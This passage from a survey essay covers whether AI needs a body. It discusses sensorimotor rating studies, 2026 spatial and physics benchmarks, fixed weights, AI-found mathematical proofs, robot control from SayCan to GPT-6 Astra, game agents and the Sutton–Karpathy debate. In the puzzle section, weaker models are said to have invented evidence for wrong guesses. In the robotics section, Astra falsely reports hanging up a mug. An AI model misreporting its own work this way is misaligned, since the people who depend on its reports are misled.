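It does try to measure the effect of images. If seeing helps, models trained on images should improve most on the aspects related to sight. For example, how easily people can picture a thing is closely related to sight, with a correlation of 0.69, while taste is hardly related, at 0.01. Across the 18 aspects, the strength of this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

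This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images. Gemini 1.0 had also trained on images and video, yet it was not as close to people as they were to each other on any of the sensory aspects. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, matched people about as well as GPT-4 did. Better training on text may therefore explain a good part of the improvement that the study associates with images.

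Ratings like these measure knowledge *about* experience. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) notes that models also match people well on how familiar a word is and how old children are when they learn it. A model can estimate that age without having had a childhood. Similarly, a model could accurately rate how much "kick" involves the feet and legs and still be unable to kick a ball, or to tell from a photograph whether somebody could reach one.

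### Space and everyday physics in 2026

By 2026 the leading models could work directly from images, so researchers could test them on scenes instead of words. In September, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models 55 sets of visual tests for *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on most sets. It matched people on spatial questions about flat images and came close on questions about three-dimensional scenes.

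Harder tests appeared in the next two months. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has 125 kinds of puzzle that a player solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one, the player has to get a sofa round the corner of a corridor. If the sofa jams, the next picture shows it stuck, and the player has to pull it back and turn it. Other puzzles involve folding, reflected light, or predicting how something will roll or fall. There is no time limit, and people take about 33 seconds on average. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a scene will look after a change, such as a rotation.

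| Test | People | Best model | Which model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Spatial questions, flat images (Rasheed and colleagues) | 95.8 | 96.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Spatial questions, three dimensions or several views (Rasheed and colleagues) | 94.1 | 89.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Counting objects (Rasheed and colleagues) | 94.0 | 82.7 | GPT-6 Astra |
| All interactive puzzles (Ding and colleagues) | 94.1 | 74.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
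| Planning ahead, or predicting rolling and falling (Ding and colleagues) | 93.3 | 76.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Tracking or predicting movement over time (Ding and colleagues) | 94.7 | 54.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Predicting a changed scene (*SpaceCast-Bench*) | 87.2 | 58.0 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

The gap is small when a model answers a question about a picture and larger when it has to follow movement, or act, look at the result and act again. This fits the view that handling things teaches people something that descriptions don't. But most of the strongest models' failures on the interactive puzzles came from misreading the screen, which is more a problem with vision than with spatial reasoning. Weaker models often made a wrong guess early and then made up evidence for it instead of correcting it.

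The puzzles also favour people. Ding and colleagues wanted tests that websites could use to block programs, so they kept only puzzles that people find easy. A score of 74% on them doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra has three-quarters of a person's spatial ability. The gap on *SpaceCast-Bench* may be smaller for the largest models, since the best-scoring model on it is from Google's cheaper range.

The evidence on everyday physics is less clear. The best of the six models tested in *TriPhysBench* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.50 out of 1 on physics questions about videos. Many of the questions require measurements and formulas, so many people would do badly too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used simpler, written questions. In one, Ali knocks over a full glass, and 95% of people answered that the table gets wet. In another, a glass and a cup are on a table and Ali pushes the cup off,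 and only 45% answered that the glass doesn't break. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model, favoured the right answer to both. Some of the people had probably read carelessly. Still, Demis Hassabis once doubted that an AI that had read Wikipedia would know that a dropped glass smashes, and even small models now get much harder questions about glasses right.

Rasheed and colleagues found that models were better at describing what a picture shows than at measuring it. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt a three-dimensional scene from several pictures, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised program. It scored 92.5 on mathematics problems that include pictures, against 78.7 for people, but it scored below people at counting objects. This fits the pattern Hans Moravec described in 1988.

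Practice without a body closes some of this gap. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked solutions to new versions of their puzzles. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, higher than that of the best large model with public weights. It also improved by 9.9 points on questions about real videos of indoor scenes, although it had practised only with a simulated mouse. A program produced the solutions, so the model was copying correct moves, not exploring. The language-first route proposes this order, with language training first and practice afterwards.

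### Weights that stay fixed

A player who gets one sofa round the corner will be quicker with the next. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so it usually won't be quicker the second time unless the first attempt is still in its context window.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, consider this the basic fault of large language models, which they describe as static. They say that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and that maintaining a separate set of weights for every customer would be expensive for a company. Fellous and colleagues still described the problem in much the same way in January 2026. They contrast it with sleep, when people's brains add the day's memories while hardly disturbing older ones.

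Developers have found several ways around this limit. Many assistants save text notes about a user or project and reread them later. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills, just as written notes are a poor way to remember how to ride a bicycle. Companies also collect examples of how the product is used and train the next version on them, so it learns from experience, but only every few months.

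That delay can be much shorter. In September 2025 the company Cursor described how it retrains the model that suggests code as programmers type. The training rewards suggestions that programmers accept, and Cursor releases new versions several times a day. The model does keep learning after release, but only from a single narrow task with a clear reward, and every user gets the same model.

Language models are less advanced at learning from their own reading. In 2025 researchers at MIT had a language model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. It could then answer 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When it repeated this with further passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

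A model can now learn while in use, but the criticism that it can't still applies to learning that is continuous, broad and personal. A body wouldn't fix this by itself. OpenAI's robot hand adjusted to each cube within an attempt, but did so without changing its weights. And a program without a physical body could learn continuously from the web. Paolo and colleagues effectively accept this, since they count a network router as embodied if it senses traffic, controls it and keeps learning from the results.

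### Proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Some of the results are about space. GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model had constructed "exotic" four-dimensional spheres. These can be matched to an ordinary four-dimensional sphere by stretching and creasing, but not smoothly. Their existence disproves a major conjecture in topology, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has confirmed the main result. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) described another OpenAI result, about the shortest routes along the edges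 of many-sided shapes in high dimensions.

Goertzel and Rodney Brooks both thought that abstract reasoning builds on moving and perceiving. The systems that found these results never learned to walk, yet they proved theorems about space that the best human geometers could not. This makes it hard to argue that a machine needs its own body to reason at the highest level, at least in mathematics.

One limit on what these results imply for general intelligence is that the systems learned from mathematics written by people with bodies. A committee of physicists and mathematicians accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together. But the committee wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests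 on. The results therefore don't show that minds without bodies could have invented mathematics. This matters little when choosing where to start, because people have already written the mathematics down.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to these systems. It consists of symbols, so a written proof leaves out much less than a written account of washing dishes. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof immediately and without mistakes, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward. Few kinds of work can be checked so quickly and reliably, and there is no such test for whether a new way of running a hospital ward is better.

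Finally, the leading models of 2026 are trained on images as well as text, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve them at mathematics, programming and using computers. A model that writes a proof, runs a checker, reads the error and tries again gets feedback from something outside its own words. The proofs are therefore evidence for *starting* with language, but much weaker evidence about whether text alone would have been enough, because nobody has built a system of this strength from text alone.

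### Whether a body is necessary

The results haven't ended the dispute, partly because the people in it mean different things by intelligence.

Ma and Narayanan think that grounding is necessary but a body is not. They compared five published definitions and drew four requirements from them: having goals, predicting, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. They think language models have shown that prediction needs no grounding, but that the other three requirements do. A system can't pursue a goal unless some outcomes are better than others, and it can't learn what causes what without acting and seeing the result. A digital world is enough for this, because files, websites and proof checkers also respond consistently to what a program does.

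They deal with physical intuition mainly by defining intelligence as mastery of one's own environment. By that definition, they argue, an agent that operates on the internet doesn't need to know how objects fall. This is true of an agent that sells data processing, but it's less convincing for one that people consider general, because they will soon ask it to do tasks that require physical intuition, such as planning a kitchen.

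Fellous and colleagues suggest that a body is necessary, though not sufficient. They define intelligence as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. By this standard an octopus is intelligent, while a program that proves theorems but has no need to survive may not be. They write that a body may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to the "actual" kind. It isn't clear how to test for the difference. They count simulated bodies as bodies, so their hypothesis doesn't require a robot.

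Spiegel requires an AGI to solve problems that arise in the physical world, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. If it has to do these things itself, it needs a body by definition, and no theorem could refute that. He also argues, independently of this definition, that joining separately trained systems for text, images and action will fail because each will have its own version of a concept. A model might describe a knot correctly, recognise one in a photograph and still have no single concept of a knot that it could use to untie one. He would prefer one system for all perception and one for all action, which would learn together. The strong results on images and weak results on interactive puzzles are roughly what he would expect, but Qwen3.5-9B's progress after practice suggests that the parts can learn to work together later.

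Tan and Jaiswal wrote in 2023 that language is always somebody's interpretation. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but it leaves out where the toys are and whether a person could walk between them. They also argue that even abstract planning depends on physical limits. A system can't plan a route for a machine unless it knows how high the ceilings are and how much weight the floor can bear. This is a good argument for giving a planner measurements and pictures, but it doesn't show that the planner must have walked the route. Architects plan buildings they have never been inside, although they have been inside others. Part of Tan and Jaiswal's evidence is also out of date, because they relied on the poor scores of 2023 models in tests of common sense.

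Paolo and colleagues call embodiment the necessary next step, and they cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Pairs of kittens saw the same surroundings from a small carousel, but only one kitten in each pair moved it by walking. The kittens that rode passively didn't learn to guide their movements by sight. This is strong evidence that animals need to act to learn to act, but weaker evidence about thinking, and the passive kittens recovered within a few days once they could walk around freely. Paolo and colleagues count a router as embodied and expect that personal assistants could one day count too, so their disagreement with Ma and Narayanan is largely about what counts as embodied. Both groups want a system that acts in some environment and learns from what happens.

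Bakshi considers the dispute too narrow. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, of which symbol grounding is only one, and argues that progress on one doesn't carry over to the rest. The list includes conditions drawn from law and economics, and he admits that some of them may be less fundamental than he suggests.

If AGI covers only intellectual work, it doesn't need to include Spiegel's car repairs, but it still needs to include perception. Pathologists do intellectual work, and much of it consists of looking at cells. Rasheed and colleagues report that people scored 82.0 on tests of microscope and pathology images, while GPT-6 Astra scored 23.8. But a specialised vision program, which also had no body, scored 57.1, so GPT-6 Astra's low score came mostly from a lack of training on the right pictures.

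For most intellectual work, then, the question is how much a system can learn from pictures, videos and simulations, and how efficiently. Ma and Narayanan concede that a machine could learn physical intuition from recordings, but they think this would be extremely inefficient and that having a body may turn out to be the only practical way.

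## 2022 to 2026, language models used to control robots and virtual characters

For decades nobody could properly test the idea of learning language first and adding a body later, because no program used language well enough to be worth putting in a robot. By 2022 Google had such a program, PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Google's sister company Everyday Robots had one-armed robots on wheels in an office kitchen. Over the next fifteen months, Google's researchers connected language models to these robots in three ways, with the language model doing more of the work each time.

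### SayCan

A language model that receives the message "I spilled my drink, can you help?" may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if the robot doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided this by making the model choose from a list of 551 short skills, such as "find a sponge". Their system, SayCan, gives each skill a score:

score = P(useful next step | instruction) × P(success | current scene)

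The language model estimates the first probability by rating how likely the skill's name is to be the next line of a plan. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the second probability from the camera image. Its reward during training was 1 when the robot carried out the command and 0 when it didn't.

Suppose no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The second network might estimate a 0.02 chance of success for picking up the sponge and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.01 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan adds that step to the plan and scores every skill again, until "done" gets the highest score.

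The team tried 101 instructions, and people judged whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried it out:

| Version | Right plan | Carried out |
|---|---:|---:|
| SayCan in a copy of the kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan in the real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with a weaker language model, in the copy | 70% | 61% |
| Without the second probability, in the copy | 67% | Not tested |
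| Without a language model for planning, matching instructions to known commands | Not tested | 9% |

The language model mattered most when an instruction left out a lot. For example, when someone asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the robot brought water and an apple. The robot also got better results with a better language model, even though its motor skills stayed the same.

Those skills were often the weak point. When the team added drawers, SayCan planned all 21 tasks correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. This fits Hans Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement. The language model also received no images. Its only information about the kitchen came through the second probability, which might not reflect that a can had slipped from the robot's hand.

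### PaLM-E

In March 2023 Danny Driess and colleagues at Google introduced PaLM-E, which let the language model take images as input. Extra networks turned camera images, or measurements of where the robot and nearby objects were, into lists of numbers like those a language model uses to represent words. PaLM-E inserted these lists among those for the words, so a question could contain a picture in the middle of a sentence.

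PaLM-E still produced a plan in words, and separate networks moved the robot. But PaLM-E could process a new image after each step and change the plan. If someone moved a bag of chips while the robot was fetching it, PaLM-E could output an instruction to pick it up again.

Training a model on robot tasks together with pictures and text from the web more than doubled its success on some of those tasks, compared with training on them alone. The smallest version of the model lost 87% of its score on tests of writing after learning to use images, while the largest, with 562 billion weights, lost about 4%. This was encouraging for the language-first route because it suggested that a big enough model could learn to use a new kind of input and keep most of its language ability.

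### RT-2, from a picture to a movement

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, had the model write the movements too. They called this kind of system a vision-language-action model. One version handles the instruction "I'm hungry" like this:

1. The model receives a camera image and the instruction.
2. It writes a short plan in words, which is to pick up a chocolate snack bar.
3. It writes the numbers 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255.
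4. The robot's software turns the numbers into a movement. The first number controls whether the attempt ends. The next three move the hand along three axes, the following three rotate it, and the last one sets the gripper.
5. The robot moves slightly, takes a new picture and starts again.

Each of the last seven numbers selects one of 256 steps across a range, so 128 means almost no movement and 136 means a small one. The model treats these numbers as ordinary tokens. One of the two models used to build RT-2 already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. The other didn't, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent the steps.

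The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights, far too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three movement commands a second. That was fast enough to pick up a snack but too slow to catch a moving object.

The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier network with only 35 million weights. RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, and about three times as often on instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a can to the person wearing glasses.

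RT-2 learned its movements from robot data, not from the web. It could put an apple on a picture of the number 3 because it had already learned to pick things up and put them down, and its web pretraining let it work out where the apple should go.

### Control with and without pretraining

The RT-2 experiments also directly tested whether starting with language helps a model control a robot. Brohan and colleagues trained a version with 5 billion weights on robot data alone, and it succeeded on about 9% of unfamiliar tasks. The same network succeeded on about 44% when they started with pretrained weights and trained it on web and robot data together. The version with 55 billion weights reached about 63%.

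Later experiments had similar results. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) found that performance fell by more than 20% on every benchmark it used when the pretraining was removed. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) had a robot place objects on pictures of emojis, which are common on the web but absent from robot data. It found that pretraining supplied general knowledge of what things look like, further training on varied robot data connected this knowledge to objects on a table, and a final round specialised the robot for its task.

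These tests don't isolate the effect of language, because the pretrained models had learned from images as well as text. *VLM4VLA* (2026) tried to separate the two and found that the part of the model that processes images limited control more than the part that processes language. Pretraining helped consistently, but a model's scores on general tests poorly predicted how well it would control a robot.

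The comparison with training from scratch is also uneven, since the pretrained network has had far more data of every kind. A fairer comparison would be with a network pretrained on a large amount of data other than language. World-action models, for example, start from a network that generates video, then learn to predict future images and robot movements together. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, explains that such a model has learned how scenes change but not how to follow instructions. A vision-language-action model has learned to follow instructions, but it learns about physics only from the robot's actions.

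The two designs may merge. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) trains both kinds of model with the same method, which includes learning from what the camera will see next. So there is good evidence that a robot shouldn't start learning from scratch, but much weaker evidence that language has to come before video.

### The models of 2026

Generating movements one token at a time is slow. In October 2024 Physical Intelligence, a company whose founders include several researchers who worked on SayCan, introduced π0, which attaches a second network to a pretrained vision-language model. The second network produces smooth movements in short bursts, at up to 50 commands a second.

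Its successor, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in a new one as a version trained there. It did less well on longer jobs. The best entry in a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household tasks used a model based on π0.5 and scored 26%, including credit for partly finished work.

By November 2026, Physical Intelligence had developed its π0.7 model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the model folded clothes with two large industrial arms, although its training data included folding only with much smaller arms. Customers can now adapt the company's models through an online service, but the process described in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) still starts with the customer uploading data.

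Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work much as SayCan did. One model talks to people, plans and checks progress, and a vision-language-action model moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. A smaller version can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

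The model's success rate depends a lot on the robot's hand. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review of DeepMind's figures by the software company eesel, gives a rate of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, but 40% for a ziplock bag task with a five-fingered hand. DeepMind announced version 2.5 on November 10. Its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, promises "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates.

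### OpenAI's return to robotics

OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024, four years after closing the first one. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI also partnered with the robot maker Figure until February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI. OpenAI is now building a humanoid and hopes to show it in 2027.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers expected to make progress by building on video models such as Sora. Wojciech Zaremba had suggested something similar in 2021. The researchers then found that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, could control robots. In November the company broke up the robotics team and moved its researchers into the main research group. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said OpenAI probably regards robotics as "no longer a special problem". The company was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation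 is only moderate evidence about the technology.

Better evidence comes from tests on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as hanging up mugs. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of the tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best model trained specifically to control robots and 0.88% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) raised Astra's success rate to 81.9% with two changes that left its weights the same. Astra first studied recorded demonstrations and wrote notes and small programs for its own use. It also got up to ten times the usual number of steps, so it could detect a mistake and try again.

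The same study then gave Astra eight real robots, with no demonstrations and no extra training. People supplied basic information, such as where the cameras were and how far the joints could turn. These are some of the results:

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---:|
| Picking up rigid objects and putting them down | 17 of 18 |
| Picking up and dropping objects with a humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
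| Finding things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three kinds of robot | 0 of 11 |

Astra sometimes solved problems in ways that robots rarely learn from people. In one task, it had to put a flower in a vase, but the hand holding the flower blocked the camera's view of the opening. When controlling a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm to give the camera on that wrist a view into the vase. People who steer robots by remote control usually watch from where they are standing, so their demonstrations rarely include this move.

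How the model gives commands also matters. In one RoboDojo experiment without demonstrations, Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time when it specified positions for the robot's hand, 18.1% when it gave directions and distances, and 9.7% when it had to set the angle of every joint. People write about moving things in a direction far more often than they write about joint angles, which may partly explain the difference.

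Pairing Astra with the robot model π0.5 worked better than using either alone. π0.5 alone succeeded on 6.9% of these tasks. The pair succeeded on 25.8% when π0.5 proposed movements and Astra checked them four at a time. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) likewise found that Astra made useful decisions about a task but couldn't reliably control contact between fingers and objects.

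Astra is also slow. In one set of simulated tasks it succeeded more than 97% of the time, but each attempt took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost roughly a dollar. Extra attempts are harder to allow outside a simulation, because some mistakes, such as spilling a liquid, can't be undone. In other tests Astra reported that it had hung up a mug that was actually lying on the table, and it left a refrigerator open after using it.

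### The 100,000-year data gap

In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* that robots were 100,000 years of data behind language models. The estimate compares reading time with robot practice time. A large language model of that period learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read them all. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a little over one year.

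The comparison is rough, because a system learns different things from an hour of reading than from an hour of handling objects. A robot that starts from a pretrained model doesn't need practice to learn what a sponge is or why somebody might want one. But almost no text records how hard to push in a plug, so more reading won't make up for a lack of practice at that.

Goldberg doubted that the usual sources of data would close the gap soon. A person who steers a robot for eight hours produces only eight hours of data. Simulation has worked well for walking and acrobatics, but less well for handling objects. Videos show what people's hands do, but it's hard to recover the exact movements in three dimensions, and videos don't record force. He recommended using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Waymo does this with its cars, and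 so does Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded.

Supporters of simulation reply that it can run much faster than real life. In 2025 the chip company NVIDIA generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours, and reported that adding them to real data improved its robot model's performance by 40%. At that speed, generating 100,000 years of data would take about 170 years, or less than two years with a hundred times as many computers. However, the program made these demonstrations by varying a much smaller number of human ones, so they contain less new information than 6,500 hours of real demonstrations would.

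Others collect data from people instead of robots. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real-world handling data, mostly from people using hand-held devices in homes and workplaces, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. This is far more data than π0 had, but at that rate Generalist would need around 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. Physical Intelligence found that its models also learn from video filmed by people wearing cameras, and that they benefit more from this video after training on a wider variety of robots.

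GPT-6 Astra moved rigid objects reliably without extra training, which suggests that robots may need far less than 100,000 years of practice. However, OpenAI may have included some robot data in its original training. The model's failures with plugs and cloth show where practice may still be hard to replace.

### Characters in Minecraft and other games

A language model can also control a simulated body. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, at NVIDIA and several universities, built Voyager, an agent that uses GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*. In each cycle, GPT-4 suggests a task that suits what the character already has, such as making a pickaxe after collecting wood, and writes a short program to do it. Voyager runs the program, and GPT-4 uses any error messages to correct it. When another copy of GPT-4 confirms that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program in a library for later programs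 to use.

In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents based on language models. It was also the only one of these agents to reach diamond tools, and it did so without the video that OpenAI's 2022 agent had learned from. But the game's software described nearby blocks to Voyager in text and supplied ready-made commands for walking and digging, so it didn't have to see or control individual steps.

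The library partly makes up for the model's fixed weights, because a stored program for mining iron keeps working. The library also worked for a different agent, much as Novamente's dogs were meant to share their tricks.

Project Sid, which the company Altera described in 2024, put many such characters in one *Minecraft* world. Each character ran separate processes at the same time for functions such as memory, goals and conversation, and a central controller kept its words consistent with its actions. Without the controller, a character might promise to fetch wood and then go fishing. In groups of 30, characters with the same abilities took up different jobs, such as farming and guarding. In a world with 500 characters, a joke religion spread from a few priests to other towns.

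It is hard to tell how much of this the characters worked out for themselves. Their language models were trained on many descriptions of villages, taxes and religions, and may have been repeating patterns from them. Altera also acknowledged that the characters couldn't see and lacked natural drives such as survival and curiosity. Novamente's dogs and Steve Grand's norns did have one such drive, hunger.

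DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, is closer to the original idea of a virtual pet. It runs on a Gemini model, sees only the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can play many games. The first SIMA completed 31% of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled the earlier agent's success rate. It can discuss what it is doing, follow an instruction made of emojis, and act in worlds that DeepMind's Genie 3 generates. It can also practise alone, with one Gemini model setting tasks and another scoring its attempts, and DeepMind uses the results to train the next version.

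SIMA 2 does much of what Ben Goertzel hoped his talking parrots would do. Unlike Novamente's dog, it interprets "grab it" using knowledge from pretraining instead of hand-written rules, and it has to find the object in the picture. But it knew the words before it entered the game, where it learned only how to act on them. Its success therefore doesn't test Goertzel's idea that language could grow out of an animal's experience.

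The dog was also meant to learn tricks one at a time from its owner and remember them. SIMA 2's memory covers only a short stretch of recent play. If a player taught it a dance one evening, it would forget the dance by the next evening unless DeepMind had trained a new version in the meantime.

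## 2022 to 2026, renewed attempts to learn from experience before language

DeepMind's SIMA 2 learned language from text before it learned to act in games. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, thinks this order leads to a dead end. Several new companies and research groups also want AI systems to learn from experience first, though they disagree about what kind of experience.

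### Sutton and Silver's case

Sutton's best-known ally is David Silver, who led the DeepMind team that built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games. In 2017 the team built AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

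Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that imitation limits language models in a similar way. A system that copies people can become competent at what people already do, but no existing text contains the next theorem or medicine. They also thought that developers had used most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would.

Silver and Sutton don't think human ratings remove this limit, because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert who rates cake recipes, for example, rewards the ones that look good on paper. They would prefer what they call a grounded reward, such as a report from someone who has baked and eaten the cake. A fitness assistant could get its rewards from a user's sleep and resting heart rate. Another network could select which measurements count toward each user's goal, and adjust the selection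 if the user became unhappy.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But AlphaProof was built on a pretrained language model, so its success is better evidence for adding experience to text than for doing without text.

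Sutton takes a stronger position in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel. He says a language model learns what a person would say, but not what will happen. The model's weights stay the same even if a user replies unexpectedly. He also thinks such a model has no goal, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. Nothing in an ordinary conversation shows which reply was right, so he doubts that learning from text gives a system a useful head start.

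This last step is hard to defend for models that also learn by reinforcement. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets a reward when it works has a goal in Sutton's sense, and its pretraining clearly helps it succeed. Patel made a similar point about mathematics. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. The essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accepts his hypothesis about continual learning as reasonable, but objects that he uses words in unusual senses.

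Sutton also said that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thought that researchers who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. Patel answered that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so people have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. Rodney Brooks made much the same prediction about insects in 1990, and it is still untested.

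Sutton has an answer to the problem that rewards carry very little information. His ideal agent has four parts: a policy for choosing actions, an estimate of how well things are going, a way of representing its situation, and a model of what its actions will cause. The model learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is only a small part of that. But he admitted that no current method reliably makes what an agent learns in one situation carry over well to another, so researchers adjust their systems by hand until it does.

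### Karpathy's reply and how to test it

Andrej Karpathy replies that text pretraining is a crude substitute for what evolution gave animals. In an essay reposted by MarketNews, he describes it as one solution to the "cold start problem" of training a large network from scratch. He told Patel that developers are therefore building "ghosts" that imitate people, rather than building animals.

Patel objected that human DNA has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution may have supplied mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but replied that pretraining also supplies both knowledge and a way of learning. He would like researchers to find ways to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls its "cognitive core".

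Researchers have copied a small part of what evolution did. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* a program that discovered its own rule for reinforcement learning from the experience of many simulated agents. On a standard set of Atari games, the rule beat rules designed by people, and it also worked well in games the program hadn't used to discover it. The work is still far from reproducing whatever lets a zebra run within minutes of birth.

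Researchers could help decide between Sutton and Karpathy by training one agent on text first and another on experience alone, with equal computing power and in the same world, then testing both on unfamiliar tasks. Karpathy's argument implies that the agent without text would make little progress, while Sutton's implies that it would eventually overtake the other.

The AlphaGo Zero team ran a limited version of this test. A network that imitated human games was stronger at first, but one that learned by playing itself overtook it within a day. However, the team did not go on to train the imitating network through self-play. Go also has exact rules, and even two players moving at random will finish a game with a winner. Nobody has shown the same reversal in an open-ended world. With robots, the evidence so far, including Google's tests of RT-2, favours pretraining.

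The mathematical proofs of 2026 support part of each argument. AI systems went beyond existing human knowledge after reinforcement learning, as Silver and Sutton had expected, but they had started with text. On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which were worth using even though they will run out. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants.

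### Predicting features instead of words or pixels

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, also wants machines to learn about the world before language, but mostly by watching it. To predict every pixel in a video of a dog chasing a ball across a lawn, a model would have to predict how each blade of grass will move, which is nearly impossible and of little use. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts more abstract features, such as the ball's path. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that a JEPA learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

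Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind at Meta by hiding parts of videos and having it predict the features of the missing parts:

error = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖

Here x is the video with parts hidden, y is the complete video and Δ marks where the hidden parts are. E is an encoder, a network that turns video into features. P predicts the missing features, and Ē is a copy of the encoder that produces the features P should predict. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the prediction error.

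The encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every video the same features. To prevent this, the training program sets the weights of the encoder's copy to a running average of the encoder's recent weights, instead of adjusting them directly.

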